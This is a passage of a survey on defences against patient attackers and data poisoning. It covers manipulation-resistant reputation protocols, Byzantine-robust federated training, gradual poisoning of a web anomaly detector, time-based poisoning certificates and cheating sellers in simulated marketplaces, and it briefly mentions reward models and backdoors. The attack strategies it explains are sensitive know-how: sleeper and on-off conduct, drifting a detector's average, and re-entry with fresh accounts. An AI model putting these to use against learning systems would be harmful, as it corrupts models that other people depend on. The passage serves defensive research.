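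*PORE*, a later method for recommender systems, guarantees that at least r of the N items a user would normally see stay on the user's list under any attack meant to reduce overall performance. The value of r depends on the number of fake users, not on their past conduct, so a long honest phase gives them no advantage. But a dishonest seller may need only one place on the list, and if the list has ten items and r is seven, the attacker may still control three.

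### Starting with trust and withdrawing it

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies a community whose members must decide whether to deal with one another. In each round, two users have a chance to interact. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own payoff. In the motivating example, Alice can do Bob a favour at a loss of 1 to herself. The favour is worth slightly more than 1 to Bob on average, but its actual benefit is either zero or ρ. If Bob reports no benefit, most users can't tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

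The protocol guarantees, on average over its random choices, that

honest group's payoff ≥ payoff from dealing only with one another − O(ρ × ∛(NT²))

where N is the number of users and T the number of rounds. This holds for every group whose members follow the protocol, however the others behave and however many there are. With k rounds per user, each dishonest user adds a loss of order ρk^(2/3). Leaving out the unknown constant, that is 100ρ after 1,000 rounds per user and 10,000ρ after a million. The loss keeps growing, but the loss per round falls from a tenth of ρ to a hundredth.

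To achieve this, a central planner keeps a table with a probability of interaction for every pair of users. All the probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm makes small adjustments, called joins and cuts:

new probability = (1 − join − cut) × old probability + join

A cut of 0.1 with no join lowers a pair at 0.8 to 0.72. The planner never has to identify the honest group. If some group were doing much worse than it would on its own, joining its members and cutting their links to outsiders would be a large improvement. Christiano proves that the learning algorithm can't keep missing an improvement that large.

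Christiano's planner does almost the reverse of slow trust. It trusts newcomers fully and incurs some losses while it learns which accounts to cut off, whereas the Influence Limiter gives newcomers almost no influence. Honest newcomers are better off under Christiano's planner, but the total damage has no fixed cap because the bound on the loss grows with every dishonest account.

The two guarantees apply to a sleeper in much the same way. Honest users' gains from its good phase count towards their total payoff, so the sleeper can provide gains first and take them back later. Christiano's model handles stakes better, because payoffs measure what an interaction is worth to the users. A fraud over a laptop can count a hundred times as much as a good deal on a phone case. But ρ has to be large enough for the worst interaction, and the possible loss from each dishonest user grows in proportion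 to ρ.

Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, a later version of this work, states that the protocol works even if a large majority of users are malicious, and that it reaches optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user. This number doesn't grow with the community, but it can still be enormous. For the favour example, Christiano guarantees the average honest user a payoff of αεk − O(ρk^(2/3)/α), where α is the honest share of users, ε is the average net benefit of a favour and k is the number of rounds per user. With ε = 0.5, ρ = 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the guaranteed payoff becomes positive after about 120 rounds per user if 90% are honest, 4,100 if half are honest, and 64 million if one in ten is. The protocol may do better than its guarantee, but the guarantee is of little practical use to a small honest minority.

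Even a better protocol could not eliminate these losses. Christiano proves that in the worst case honest users must lose on the order of ρ√k per dishonest user just to gather enough evidence to identify the dishonest users. Ignoring constants, that is about 32ρ for k = 1,000, compared with 100ρ for the protocol.

The protocol assumes that users have verifiable identities, can broadcast messages to everyone and share a source of random numbers. Christiano notes that digital signatures and coin-flipping protocols, or a trusted central party, can replace these assumptions. A signature proves which account sent a message, but not that the account is its owner's only one.

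The payoffs must also meet one of three conditions: the two parties can pay each other, one of them is a resource such as a film with no payoff of its own, or both can expect the same payoff. For the last case, Christiano adds a digital currency that records who owes favours. Patient attackers can exploit this by doing too many favours and hoarding the currency until honest users have too little to trade with. The protocol counters this by valuing changes in the logarithm of each user's wealth, so that small amounts matter more to a user who is nearly broke and trade never has to stop. But Christiano acknowledges that honest users may gain by departing from the protocol, and that the protocol only approves or rejects proposed interactions, rather than finding the best merchant among hundreds.

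### Pooling advice and using outside information

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) applies the same kind of guarantee to users who choose among many experts, such as rules for ranking search results. Each expert learns from experience which users to advise, so a manipulator's false reports mostly affect the advice that manipulator receives. In an example with 10,000 users, 1,000 are honest and well served by the same expert, and the other 9,000 are hostile. Each user makes 100 decisions and has a million experts to choose from. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on each honest user's extra loss is about 37 if honest users learn alone. Pooling reports with everyone, including the hostile 90%, lowers the bound to about 15. It would be about 1 if the honest users knew who else was honest.

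That result requires users to see how every expert would have done, including those they didn't follow. Buyers usually know only about the product they bought. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, proves that when users see only the result of their own choice among many options, robust pooling is essentially impossible in the worst case. The group can suffer heavy losses even when one option would have caused its members no losses. This problem doesn't arise when users decide only whether to deal with a given merchant, because they then have just two options.

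Christiano obtains much better bounds by adding a map of who knows whom. The extra loss then depends on the share of honest users' connections that lead to manipulators, instead of the manipulators' share of all accounts. For a single decision, the bound is roughly the square root of this share of connections. If half of all accounts are hostile but only 1% of honest users' connections lead to them, the bound falls from about 0.7 to 0.1. Opening more accounts then gains an attacker little unless honest users connect with them. A patient attacker could still build these connections while behaving honestly before the attack.

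Prost suggests combining several reputation signals and ranking each contributor by the weakest. He proves that, in a simple linear model, either some mix of manipulations raises every signal by more than it costs, or the attacker's net gain can't exceed the gap between their strongest and weakest honest signals. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. Ranking by the weakest signal also made rank less closely related to quality for honest accounts.

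Large numbers of malicious users are also a problem for Christiano's algorithms. He suggests, as an open problem, charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that adding malicious users doesn't harm honest ones. But the damage one dishonest user can do in the interaction protocol grows with the number of rounds, so a single payment would cover only a limited period.

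## Proofs about small injections repeated over time

The Influence Limiter works because Tara eventually gives a verdict on each film. Proofs about low-rate injection can't rely on such verdicts, so they bound how far many small injections can move a model when nobody detects any of them. The bounds depend mainly on what data the system retains and how much honest data arrives alongside the injections.

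### Why the server must remember who sent what

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) studies a server that trains one model with many clients. In each round, every client sends a gradient, a list of numbers the server uses to update the model's parameters. Honest gradients are right on average but noisy, because each client computes them from a small random batch of data. A fixed group of attackers knows everything the honest clients compute and can send anything.

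Many defences replace the plain average of the gradients with a rule that resists outliers. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging, and a rule called Krum picks the one gradient that lies closest to most of the others. None of these rules uses the record of which client sent what in earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any such rule there is a training problem on which the model's error stays above the best achievable level by an amount of order

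attacker share × noise variance / curvature

The attacker share is the fraction of clients that the attacker controls. The noise variance is the average squared distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Curvature measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. More rounds of training don't remove the gap, provided there are enough clients for the attackers to imitate the honest noise in every round. The number of clients needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

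Curvature limits how far a steady push can move the model. The push moves a parameter until the slope pulling it back is equally strong, so the same push moves the model further where the error surface is flat. Noise determines how large a push can be and still pass for an honest gradient.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to a server without a memory. The example here uses 1,000 clients, a single parameter, and a noise variance and curvature of 1. In the first situation, everyone is honest, but each gradient has a 2% chance of containing a large upward push of about 7. These rare pushes are genuine information, so the best value of the parameter is 0.14. In the second, the honest clients have no noise and the best value is 0. The attacker controls 120 clients and has about 20 of them send the same large push each round.

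Either way, the server receives about 20 large pushes and 980 ordinary gradients per round. If it doesn't know who sent them, it can't tell whether to settle at 0.14 or at 0. Settling halfway leaves an excess error of 0.0025 in both cases. No number of further rounds would help the server tell the two cases apart.

With records of which client sent each update, a few hundred rounds are plenty to distinguish an attack by 120 of the 1,000 clients from the case where all are honest. When all are honest, each client sends a large push in about 2% of rounds. During the attack, each of the 120 attackers sends one in about 17% of rounds, and the other 880 clients never do.

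This is an argument for using some kind of trust score, since a trust score records who sent what, but it doesn't show that any particular score works. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a few reputation rules fall outside their theorem because they use history. They describe these rules as heuristics, though, and a heuristic that uses history can still fail for other reasons.

### How momentum exposes a steady push

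Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy has each honest client send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

new momentum = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old momentum

With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. Honest noise points in a different direction each time, so it largely cancels, and its typical size falls to a tenth or less. An attacker's push that always points the same way doesn't cancel. If the push is half as large as the typical noise, it is unremarkable in any single gradient, but in the average it is at least five times as large as the typical remaining noise. The attacker can make the push smaller to stay hidden, but a smaller push does less harm.

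The server still needs a rule for combining the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centered clipping, which limits how far each client's contribution can lie from the previous round's result and then takes the mean. Momentum and a suitable combining rule together make the model converge, in the sense that the squared size of the true gradient, averaged over all T rounds, falls towards zero at a rate of about

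√(noise variance × (1/number of clients + attacker share) / T)

Under the guarantee, a client that behaves honestly for 5,000 rounds and then turns malicious counts as an attacker from the start. Its good record earns it no extra weight, because momentum uses history only to reduce noise. A patient attacker therefore can't build up trust to exploit later.

But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole run, so it can hold even if there is a burst of harm near the end. With 100 clients, 10% attackers, a noise variance of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives an average squared gradient of 0.0033, ignoring constants. That would still allow about 33 rounds with a squared gradient as large as 1. The theorem doesn't rule out such a burst, but it also doesn't show that an attacker could cause one.

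The proof for centered clipping also assumes that attackers make up at most 10% of clients, and its error bound includes a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues didn't try to improve. They tested much larger shares of attackers by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 25 clients, five of them attackers (11 for one type of attack). Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centered clipping, lost significant accuracy to an attack that hides small pushes within the noise in honest clients' updates. Momentum generally helped every rule, and with clipping it brought accuracy close to that of training without attackers. They ran each experiment at least twice, but possibly no more, and later attacks have defeated momentum with clipping in simulation.

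Another assumption is that every honest client's gradient is correct on average for the same overall problem. This is harder to meet in federated learning, and it isn't true of phones whose owners write in different languages. Karimireddy and colleagues leave such differences as an open problem, along with backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Uneven data can lower accuracy even without an attacker. In another of their tests, 16 honest clients learned to recognise handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Krum and the two median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they treated the gradients for the other eight as outliers. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean didn't have this limit.

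### When the attackers keep changing

All of this depends on the attackers being the same clients throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues remark that if a different set of clients can be malicious in each round, their negative result applies to every algorithm, including those with memory, so convergence is impossible.

In the example with 1,000 clients, suppose the attacker can take over a different 120 clients each round and picks 20 of them at random to send the large push. Over time, every client sends it in about 2% of rounds, the same rate as when everyone is honest. Even with complete records, the server therefore learns nothing from which clients sent it.

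Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This prevents an attacker from adding new accounts between rounds. It doesn't help against an attacker who can take over a few registered phones at a time and use each for a single round. Trust scores have the same weakness, because an attacker who takes over a phone also gets its good record.

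### How far an attacker can drag an average

A designer who knows that memory is necessary must still decide how much to keep. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) answer this for one simple learner, a detector that protects a web server. The detector represents each request as a point, keeps an average of the points it has accepted, and rejects any new point more than a fixed distance r from that average. Each accepted point updates the average, so the detector can follow changes in normal traffic.

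An attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful request that lies outside the radius. The best strategy is to keep sending harmless points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the harmful request. The detector accepts each one, and the average moves a little toward the harmful request. The region moves with the average, so the next point can be slightly closer to the harmful request.

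Suppose the average begins with n honest points and the detector never forgets. The i-th attack point lies one radius from the current average and makes up about 1/(n + i) of the data, so it moves the average by about 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up these shrinking steps gives a total of about ln(1 + i/n) radii after i points. To move the average by D radii, the attacker therefore needs

n × (e^D − 1) points

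where e is about 2.718. Nelson and Joseph first proved this bound in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give their own proof.

Now suppose the detector has a fixed memory of n points. Each new point always counts for 1/n of the average and moves it by 1/n radii, however many came before. The attacker then needs only

n × D points

For n = 1,000 and D = 5, the attacker needs about 147,400 points if memory is unlimited and 5,000 if it is fixed. The fixed-memory version that Kloft and Laskov analyse most fully works just like a forgetting factor of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.999 here.

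Kloft and Laskov also examined other rules for discarding old points. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest one is no safer. They expected better protection from dropping the old point nearest to the new one, since this keeps the remaining data varied. But in simulations with a memory of 100 points, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points sent. When the data had many dimensions, the attack was faster than against the simple fading average.

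With unlimited memory, a sleeper's honest phase makes its later attack harder, the reverse of what happens with a trust score. The n in the formula counts every point that arrives before the attack begins, including the attacker's own honest ones. If the attacker waits until the detector has received 100,000 points, moving it by five radii takes 14.7 million points instead of 147,400. Such a detector is therefore easiest to attack soon after it starts.

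The exponential bound protects only against attacks that must move the average a long way. At D = 0.18, unlimited memory raises the number of points an attacker needs from 180 to 197. The web server attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested fall in this range.

### The ceiling set by honest data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice honest points keep arriving, and they pull the average back towards its original position. Let v be the attacker's share of the input, and suppose the average has moved D radii. An attack point pushes it on by 1/n radii, and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The pushes and pulls balance when

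v × 1 = (1 − v) × D, or D = v/(1 − v)

Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same ceiling and adds the speed of approach. After i points in total, the expected displacement is

(1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) × v/(1 − v)

The first factor starts at zero and rises towards 1, so the average displacement never exceeds v/(1 − v), however long the attack lasts. With a share v of 10%, the limit is 0.11 radii. An average displacement of five radii would require a share of more than 83%. Random variation around the average becomes negligible when the memory is long.

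The same balance applies when memory is unlimited, but the average approaches it far more slowly. For several shares, the table gives the ceiling and the total number of points, honest and malicious, that arrive before the average has moved 90% of the way to that ceiling. The last column is an original calculation from the same arithmetic, and both columns start from 1,000 honest points.

| Attacker's share of input | Ceiling (radii) | Points to reach 90% of it, memory of 1,000 | Points to reach 90% of it, unlimited memory |
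|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 2,400 | 10,300 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2,600 | 11,900 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2,900 | 16,800 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 4,600 | 99,000 |

Longer memory therefore delays the attacker, and honest data stops the attacker at the ceiling. A harmful request beyond the ceiling stays blocked however long the attack lasts. If the request lies well within the ceiling, a detector with a memory of 1,000 lets it through after a few thousand requests, which a busy server may receive in minutes.

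A trust score can lower the ceiling by giving the attacker's points less weight. The ceiling, in radii, is then the attacker's total weight divided by the honest contributors' total weight. If half of all points come from the attacker's new accounts, and each counts one-twentieth as much as a point from an established user, the ceiling is 0.05 radii. If those accounts behave well until they have full weight, it rises to one radius. Slowly earned trust keeps the ceiling low during the honest phase, but afterwards the ceiling depends only on the attacker's share of the input.

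The formula also assumes that attack points and honest points arrive in random order at a constant rate, which a concentrated attack violates. Suppose a server has a memory of 1,000 requests and receives 10,000 honest requests a day. If the attacker's 2% share were spread evenly, the ceiling would be 0.02 radii, and the server would be safe from a harmful request at 0.18 radii. But if the attacker sends 180 points in a row at four in the morning, when no honest requests arrive, the average moves the full 0.18 radii. The designer therefore has to limit the attacker's share over every stretch of about n points, not just over each day. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing requests for a period such as 24 hours before learning from them, to measure false alarms. Shuffling the stored requests would also restore the random order that the bound requires.

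### Using false alarms as a warning

The ceiling calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the accepted region moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the average back, and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov turn this side effect into a defence. If the share of honest requests that the detector rejects rises above a limit α, the system discards what it has learned and returns to a safe earlier state. The ceiling then becomes

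(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the input and a limit of 0.5% false alarms, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejects an honest point. The proof requires honest data to be spread symmetrically around the original average along the line of the attack. It also requires someone to know which rejected requests were honest, so the defence again needs a judge, but only for the rejected requests.

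An attacker who can't get the harmful request accepted might still trigger the reset on purpose. Each reset discards what the detector has learned about honest changes, and if operators switch off learning altogether, the detector gradually goes out of date. Kloft and Laskov don't consider attacks meant to cause false alarms.

### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these bounds on a sample of 2,950 web requests, drawn from 145,069 recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They used 69 instances of 20 real exploits as the harmful requests. Exploits are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains.

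In the first experiment, the attacker had full control of the incoming data. The detector began with 250 honest requests and, as each new request arrived, dropped the old one nearest to it. The attacker succeeded after sending roughly 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit, which is 2% to 35% of the number the detector started with. The attack progressed about half as fast as the formula for a fading average predicts, because the attacker had to build real requests that only approximated the ideal points.

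With honest traffic mixed in, the attacker's share became decisive. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. By the formula, an attacker needs 5.5% of the traffic to get the nearest one accepted and 15.2% for the farthest. Kloft and Laskov then simulated both of these extremes:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
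| Nearest (ALT-N WebAdmin) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest (IIS 5.0 WebDAV) | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are accurate for both exploits. They also found that a false-alarm limit of 0.5% was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation.

Few proofs in this field have been tested so directly on real data, but the test used only one institute's traffic and a detector much simpler than a modern neural network. The attacker followed the proof's optimal strategy and supplied a constant share of the data, so the test doesn't cover attacks that come in bursts.

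Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying the required share of traffic would be impractical on highly visible sites. On a site with a million honest requests a day, an attacker would have to send about 58,000 malicious ones to make up 5.5% of the total. On a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, the attacker would need only 58, which anyone can send. The same detector with the same settings may therefore protect a busy site but not a small one.

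### What unlimited memory gives up

Unlimited memory slows an attack whatever share of the data the attacker controls, but it makes the detector just as slow to adapt to honest change. Kloft and Laskov point out that remembering everything defeats the main purpose of a learner that updates itself.

Suppose normal traffic shifts by a tenth of a radius because the website adds a new form. A detector with a memory of 1,000 covers 90% of the shift after about 2,300 requests. One that has accumulated a million requests needs nine million more. During that time it compares new requests with an outdated average, so it is more likely to reject honest ones.

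A detector that uses only the data points cannot distinguish an honest shift from a poisoned one. Any rule that adapts to an honest shift within 2,300 requests will adapt to a poisoned one equally fast if the attacker supplies the requests. A boiling-frog attack exploits this by increasing the dose of poison slightly at each retraining. As a compromise, Kloft and Laskov recommend a large fixed memory, which slows both the attack and honest learning in proportion to the memory's length. The right length therefore depends on how fast the honest data changes.

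### Guarantees measured in months

The bounds so far depend on the number or share of poisoned points, which is hard to rely on when an attacker can open more accounts or post more pages at little expense. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure attacks by time instead. An attack's earliness is the time from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned item to the last. The attacker can add or remove any number of items during this period, but can't date an item to a time when the attacker wasn't active.

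Temporal aggregation defends against poisoning by training a separate classifier in each period, for example each month, on only the most recent data. The latest k classifiers then vote on the label of each new item. Poisoned data can affect only the classifiers whose training data includes the poisoned months, so an attack that began five months ago can change at most the five newest votes.

That makes it possible to certify individual predictions. Suppose 24 monthly classifiers each train on one month's data, and 18 of them label a headline "politics" while six label it "travel". Changing any five votes from politics to travel leaves politics ahead by 13 to 11, so no attack that started within the last five months can change the answer, however many fake headlines it adds. Changing a sixth vote could produce a tie. If all 24 classifiers agree, the certificate covers attacks that started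 within the last 11 months.

An attack that ended long ago can still influence the vote, so duration needs its own certificate. If each classifier trains on the last m months, an attack lasting t months can affect up to t + m − 1 classifiers. With m = 1, a five-month attack affects five classifiers. With m = 12, a single poisoned month affects 12 of the 24 classifiers, enough to force a tie even if the vote would otherwise have been unanimous.

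Wang and Feizi evaluated the method on 191,939 headlines published by the news website HuffPost between February 2012 and December 2017. Classifiers had to assign each headline to one of 41 categories, using only data from earlier months. The test set was the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data, the method's accuracy stayed close to that. For a sizable share of headlines, it guaranteed the correct answer against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi computed these guarantees from the classifiers' votes and didn't need to run an attack, because the proof covers every attack within the time limit.

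In the same data, old evidence hurt accuracy in one category and helped in another, so no single length of memory suits both. When Wang and Feizi trained a single classifier on the last 12 months instead of only the last month, accuracy fell from 59.00% to 25.56% on world news but rose from 52.30% to 62.26% on travel.

The certificate is strong against a sleeper. Ten honest years contain no poisoned items, so they don't count as part of the attack, and they earn the attacker nothing because the method ignores who sent each item. A three-month burst can change three votes, whoever sends it. Sybil identities don't help either, since the number of items doesn't matter.

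The method is much weaker against low-rate injection and on-off attacks. An attack's duration runs from the first poisoned item to the last, including any honest months between them, so poisoning one week in January and another in December counts as an attack of almost a year. Adding a few false headlines every month for two years exceeds the time limit for every prediction that 24 classifiers can make. Wang and Feizi note that when training periods are short, the method also limits the effect of a small number of poisoned items, because each one reaches only a few classifiers. That helps against an attacker with very few items, but one item in each of 12 months could, in the worst case, affect 12 classifiers.

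The guarantee also depends on trustworthy dates. Wang and Feizi suggest using the upload date or the time the collector first saw an item. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a research summary from the software company ServiceNow, describes how an attacker can buy web domains that a training set draws on and insert bad data. If a collector keeps the original date but downloads the page again later, the new owner's content will carry a date from before the attack began.

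### Certificates against an attacker who watches

ServiceNow's research for the AISTATS 2025 conference concerns an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts the poison at each step. Kloft and Laskov also assume an attacker with full knowledge of the current model, but worked out the best attack by hand for one detector. ServiceNow's researchers aim for a more general method that calculates a limit on the damage numerically.

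In their setting, a learner updates its parameters after each data point, and each point has a fixed chance of being poisoned. The attacker tries to maximise a chosen measure of loss, such as the distance between the true average of some data and the learner's estimate of it. The certificate is an upper bound on the loss any such attacker can cause. It does not cover whether the system will identify the attacker.

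The researchers also use the bound to choose the learner's settings, looking for a low loss when there is no attack and a low upper bound when there is one. In a test on estimating averages, they tuned the defence on 10 randomly chosen normal (bell-shaped) distributions and evaluated it on a set of 50. The defence made the estimates much more accurate across a range of learning rates and shares of poisoned data.

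ServiceNow suggests applying the method to fraud detection and to reward models, which learn from human feedback how to score an AI system's answers. Both are much harder problems than estimating an average. The assumption of a fixed chance of poisoning also poorly describes a sleeper, whose share of harmful data is zero for months and then jumps. A designer could calculate the certificate for the highest share the attacker might reach, but would have to know that share in advance.

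## Experiments on marketplaces and traffic monitors

Proofs exist only for systems simple enough to analyse. For other systems, researchers simulate particular attackers and measure how well those attackers do. Simulations of patient attackers go back to at least 2005, well before federated learning or AI agents with shared memories. The early ones tested peer-to-peer networks, online marketplaces and internet traffic monitors.

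### Alternating between good and bad conduct

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), simulated a network of 1,024 computers, or nodes, that deal with one another directly and rate each transaction. A random share of the nodes was malicious. The system updates each node's trust score once per period:

trust = α × current conduct + β × history + γ × (current conduct − history)

Current conduct is the average rating in the latest period, and history is a weighted average of earlier periods, up to a fixed memory length. The last term responds to sudden change. Its weight γ is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves, so trust falls faster than it rises.

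In one test, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. A node with a perfect record that turns entirely bad then falls from 1 to 0.6 in one period, while a node with an entirely bad record that turns good rises from 0 to only 0.25. Without the γ term, the two scores would be 0.8 and 0.2. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend a γ for declines that is larger than β, which would wipe out a perfect score in one period, but the γ for declines in this test was only a quarter of β.

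The history can also be averaged pessimistically, by weighting each period by the inverse of its rating, so that good periods can't easily offset a bad one. For example, nine periods rated 1 and one rated 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.91 but a pessimistic average of 0.53.

The simulations measured an attacker's cost as the average amount by which its conduct exceeds its trust score. If a node behaves perfectly half the time and its score averages 0.3, the cost is 0.2. Without TrustGuard's formula, the cost was close to zero, so attackers' trust scores roughly matched their average conduct. The measure excludes what the attacker gains from each harmful act, so an attack can be profitable even when its cost is high.

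When attackers switched between good and bad conduct every ten periods, memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods produced costs to the attackers in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Extending the memory from 10 periods to 15, longer than the attackers' cycle, tripled the cost. Part of that increase may come from other settings, because the test with the longest memory also gave history more weight than the test with the shortest. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the memory length can match its cycle to it, so the threefold increase applies only to attackers who don't adjust. Those who do must still behave well for longer at a time.

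Switching at random times cost the attacker 2.28 times as much as regular alternation, choosing a random level of conduct and keeping it for a while cost 2.08 times as much, and varying conduct in a smooth wave cost 1.36 times as much. Attackers on random schedules often fail to attack when their trust is highest, and those whose conduct worsens gradually lose trust before they have done much damage. None of the four schedules represents an attacker who watches its own score and chooses each act accordingly.

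With a memory of only ten periods, an attacker who had behaved badly for 100 periods recovered its trust in ten more. Srivatsa and colleagues lengthened the memory by storing averages over spans of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more periods, so that eight numbers cover the last 255. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas had earlier found that the latest period alone is enough, but his analysis assumed rational participants and error-free feedback. Srivatsa and colleagues argue that a longer history is useful in practice because it smooths out mistaken and dishonest ratings.

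Slow feedback reduced the attacker's cost in TrustGuard, where a trusted server settles disputes about transactions but isn't always online. An attacker can cheat just after the server goes offline and keep a good score until the server returns. An absence lasting 5% of the memory length lowered the attacker's cost by 10%, and an absence of 30% lowered it by 34%. If the same ratio held for a marketplace where complaints take 14 days, its memory would have to cover 280 days to keep the reduction to 10%.

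These tests assumed honest ratings. Srivatsa and colleagues separately tested two ways of weighting raters when some ratings were dishonest. Weighting raters by their own trust scores failed against collusion, even when few nodes were malicious, because colluders could raise each other's scores. This method also makes the doubtful assumption that a node that provides good service will rate its competitors honestly. The second method weights each rater by how closely its past ratings match those of the node requesting advice, and remained accurate when many nodes colluded. A patient attacker could probably exploit this method too, by rating most nodes accurately and lying about one, much as the malicious workers did in Miao and colleagues' work on crowdsourcing.

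Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, applied trust scores to ad hoc networks, in which devices relay one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. The devices compute the scores themselves, without a central server, and use them to choose safer routes and find malicious devices. In simulations, the scores significantly increased the network's throughput and helped detect malicious devices. Sun and colleagues also simulated attacks on the scores and defences against those attacks.

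Devices in such networks sometimes fail by accident, so a trust score has to let them regain trust. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015) describes how an on-off attacker exploits this by disguising harmful acts as temporary errors, and finds that existing schemes can't tell the two apart. This is the same forgetting trade-off, caused here by the need to forgive accidental failures.

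Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that, against four published trust models, an attacker can always find a cycle of good and bad conduct that works indefinitely. Against a fifth model, AER, no fixed cycle works forever. They also proved that, under AER, an attacker needs more good acts in each cycle to reach a given level of trust. An attacker could respond with ever longer honest phases, but would then do less and less harm per honest act.

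### Cheating in a simulated marketplace

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, measured how much sellers earn by cheating in a simulated marketplace. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days with 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random on half of their sales, and 250 used the attack being tested. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated.

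All sellers charged the same price for the same product, with a profit margin of 25%. An honest seller made $25 on a $100 sale, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept all $100. A seller who always cheated could therefore earn more than an honest seller with just over a quarter of the sales.

Kerr and Cohen tested five trust systems:

- The Beta score pools all buyers' reports and, in this test, gives every report equal weight.
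- TRAVOS uses a similar score but relies on the buyer's own experience when there is enough of it, and otherwise discounts other buyers' reports according to their past accuracy.
- Yu and Singh's system also consults others only when the buyer's own experience is insufficient, and it keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence of dishonesty.
- Tran and Cohen's system uses only the buyer's own experience.
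- Basic Trunits makes sellers stake units of trust on every sale, in proportion to its value. The operator holds the units until the buyer reports, then returns them with a bonus or confiscates them.

In the sleeper attack, each seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened a new account. Complaints took 14 days to arrive, so the cheating phase was almost over before the first one came in. In the re-entry attack, sellers cheated from the first day and replaced their accounts regularly. In a third attack, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales. The table shows an attacking seller's average profit over the last 500 days as a percentage of an honest seller's.

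| Trust system | Random cheating | Sleeper | Re-entry | Cheating on large sales | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 229% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 310% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 263% | 200% | 723% |
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 292% | 35% | 578% |

Under the Beta score, sleepers earned less than honest sellers, and slightly less than sellers who cheated at random. The sleepers did well in their first cycle, but by the time they returned under new names, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown ones. Slowly earned trust resisted the attack here because established sellers were available and everyone could see their records.

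Re-entry sellers, who skipped the honest phase, earned far more than sleepers under the Beta score and did better under every other system except Yu and Singh's, where the two were about equal. Because accounts were free, sellers had little need to build trust before cheating. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to sleepers, because the re-entry sellers also advertised all 1,000 products, including those they couldn't supply. Their offers crowded out honest ones, so buyers had fewer chances to learn whom to trust.

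The profits also depend on the 25% margin. Under the Beta score, re-entry sellers sold 57% as much by value as honest sellers. With the same sales and a 60% margin, they would have earned slightly less than honest sellers.

Cheating on large sales was profitable under four of the five systems, which didn't factor in a sale's value when they updated trust. Under the fifth, Basic Trunits, the attackers earned only 35% as much as honest sellers. Basic Trunits requires sellers to stake more trust on more valuable sales, so the trust earned by selling a few phone cases isn't enough to sell a laptop. Sellers can't reuse the staked trust until the buyer gives a verdict, so it can't back a second fraud in the meantime. This is strong evidence for tying trust to the value at risk, though the system still gave newcomers free trust units, which sellers exploited by re-entering as newcomers.

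TRAVOS did worse than the Beta score against every planned attack. Kerr and Cohen attribute this partly to its cautious use of other buyers' reports. Its users were slow to act on warnings, and those with enough experience of a seller ignored them altogether. In this simulation, however, every buyer reported honestly and every report reached everyone, so TRAVOS's defence against lying reviewers hurt its results and brought no benefit.

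Attackers could also profit without cheating any buyer. In another test, attackers offered the same products through many accounts at once, which raised their profits to between 307% and 521% of an honest seller's. If one honest seller and one attacker with nine accounts offer the same item to a buyer who knows none of them, the attacker wins the sale nine times in ten.

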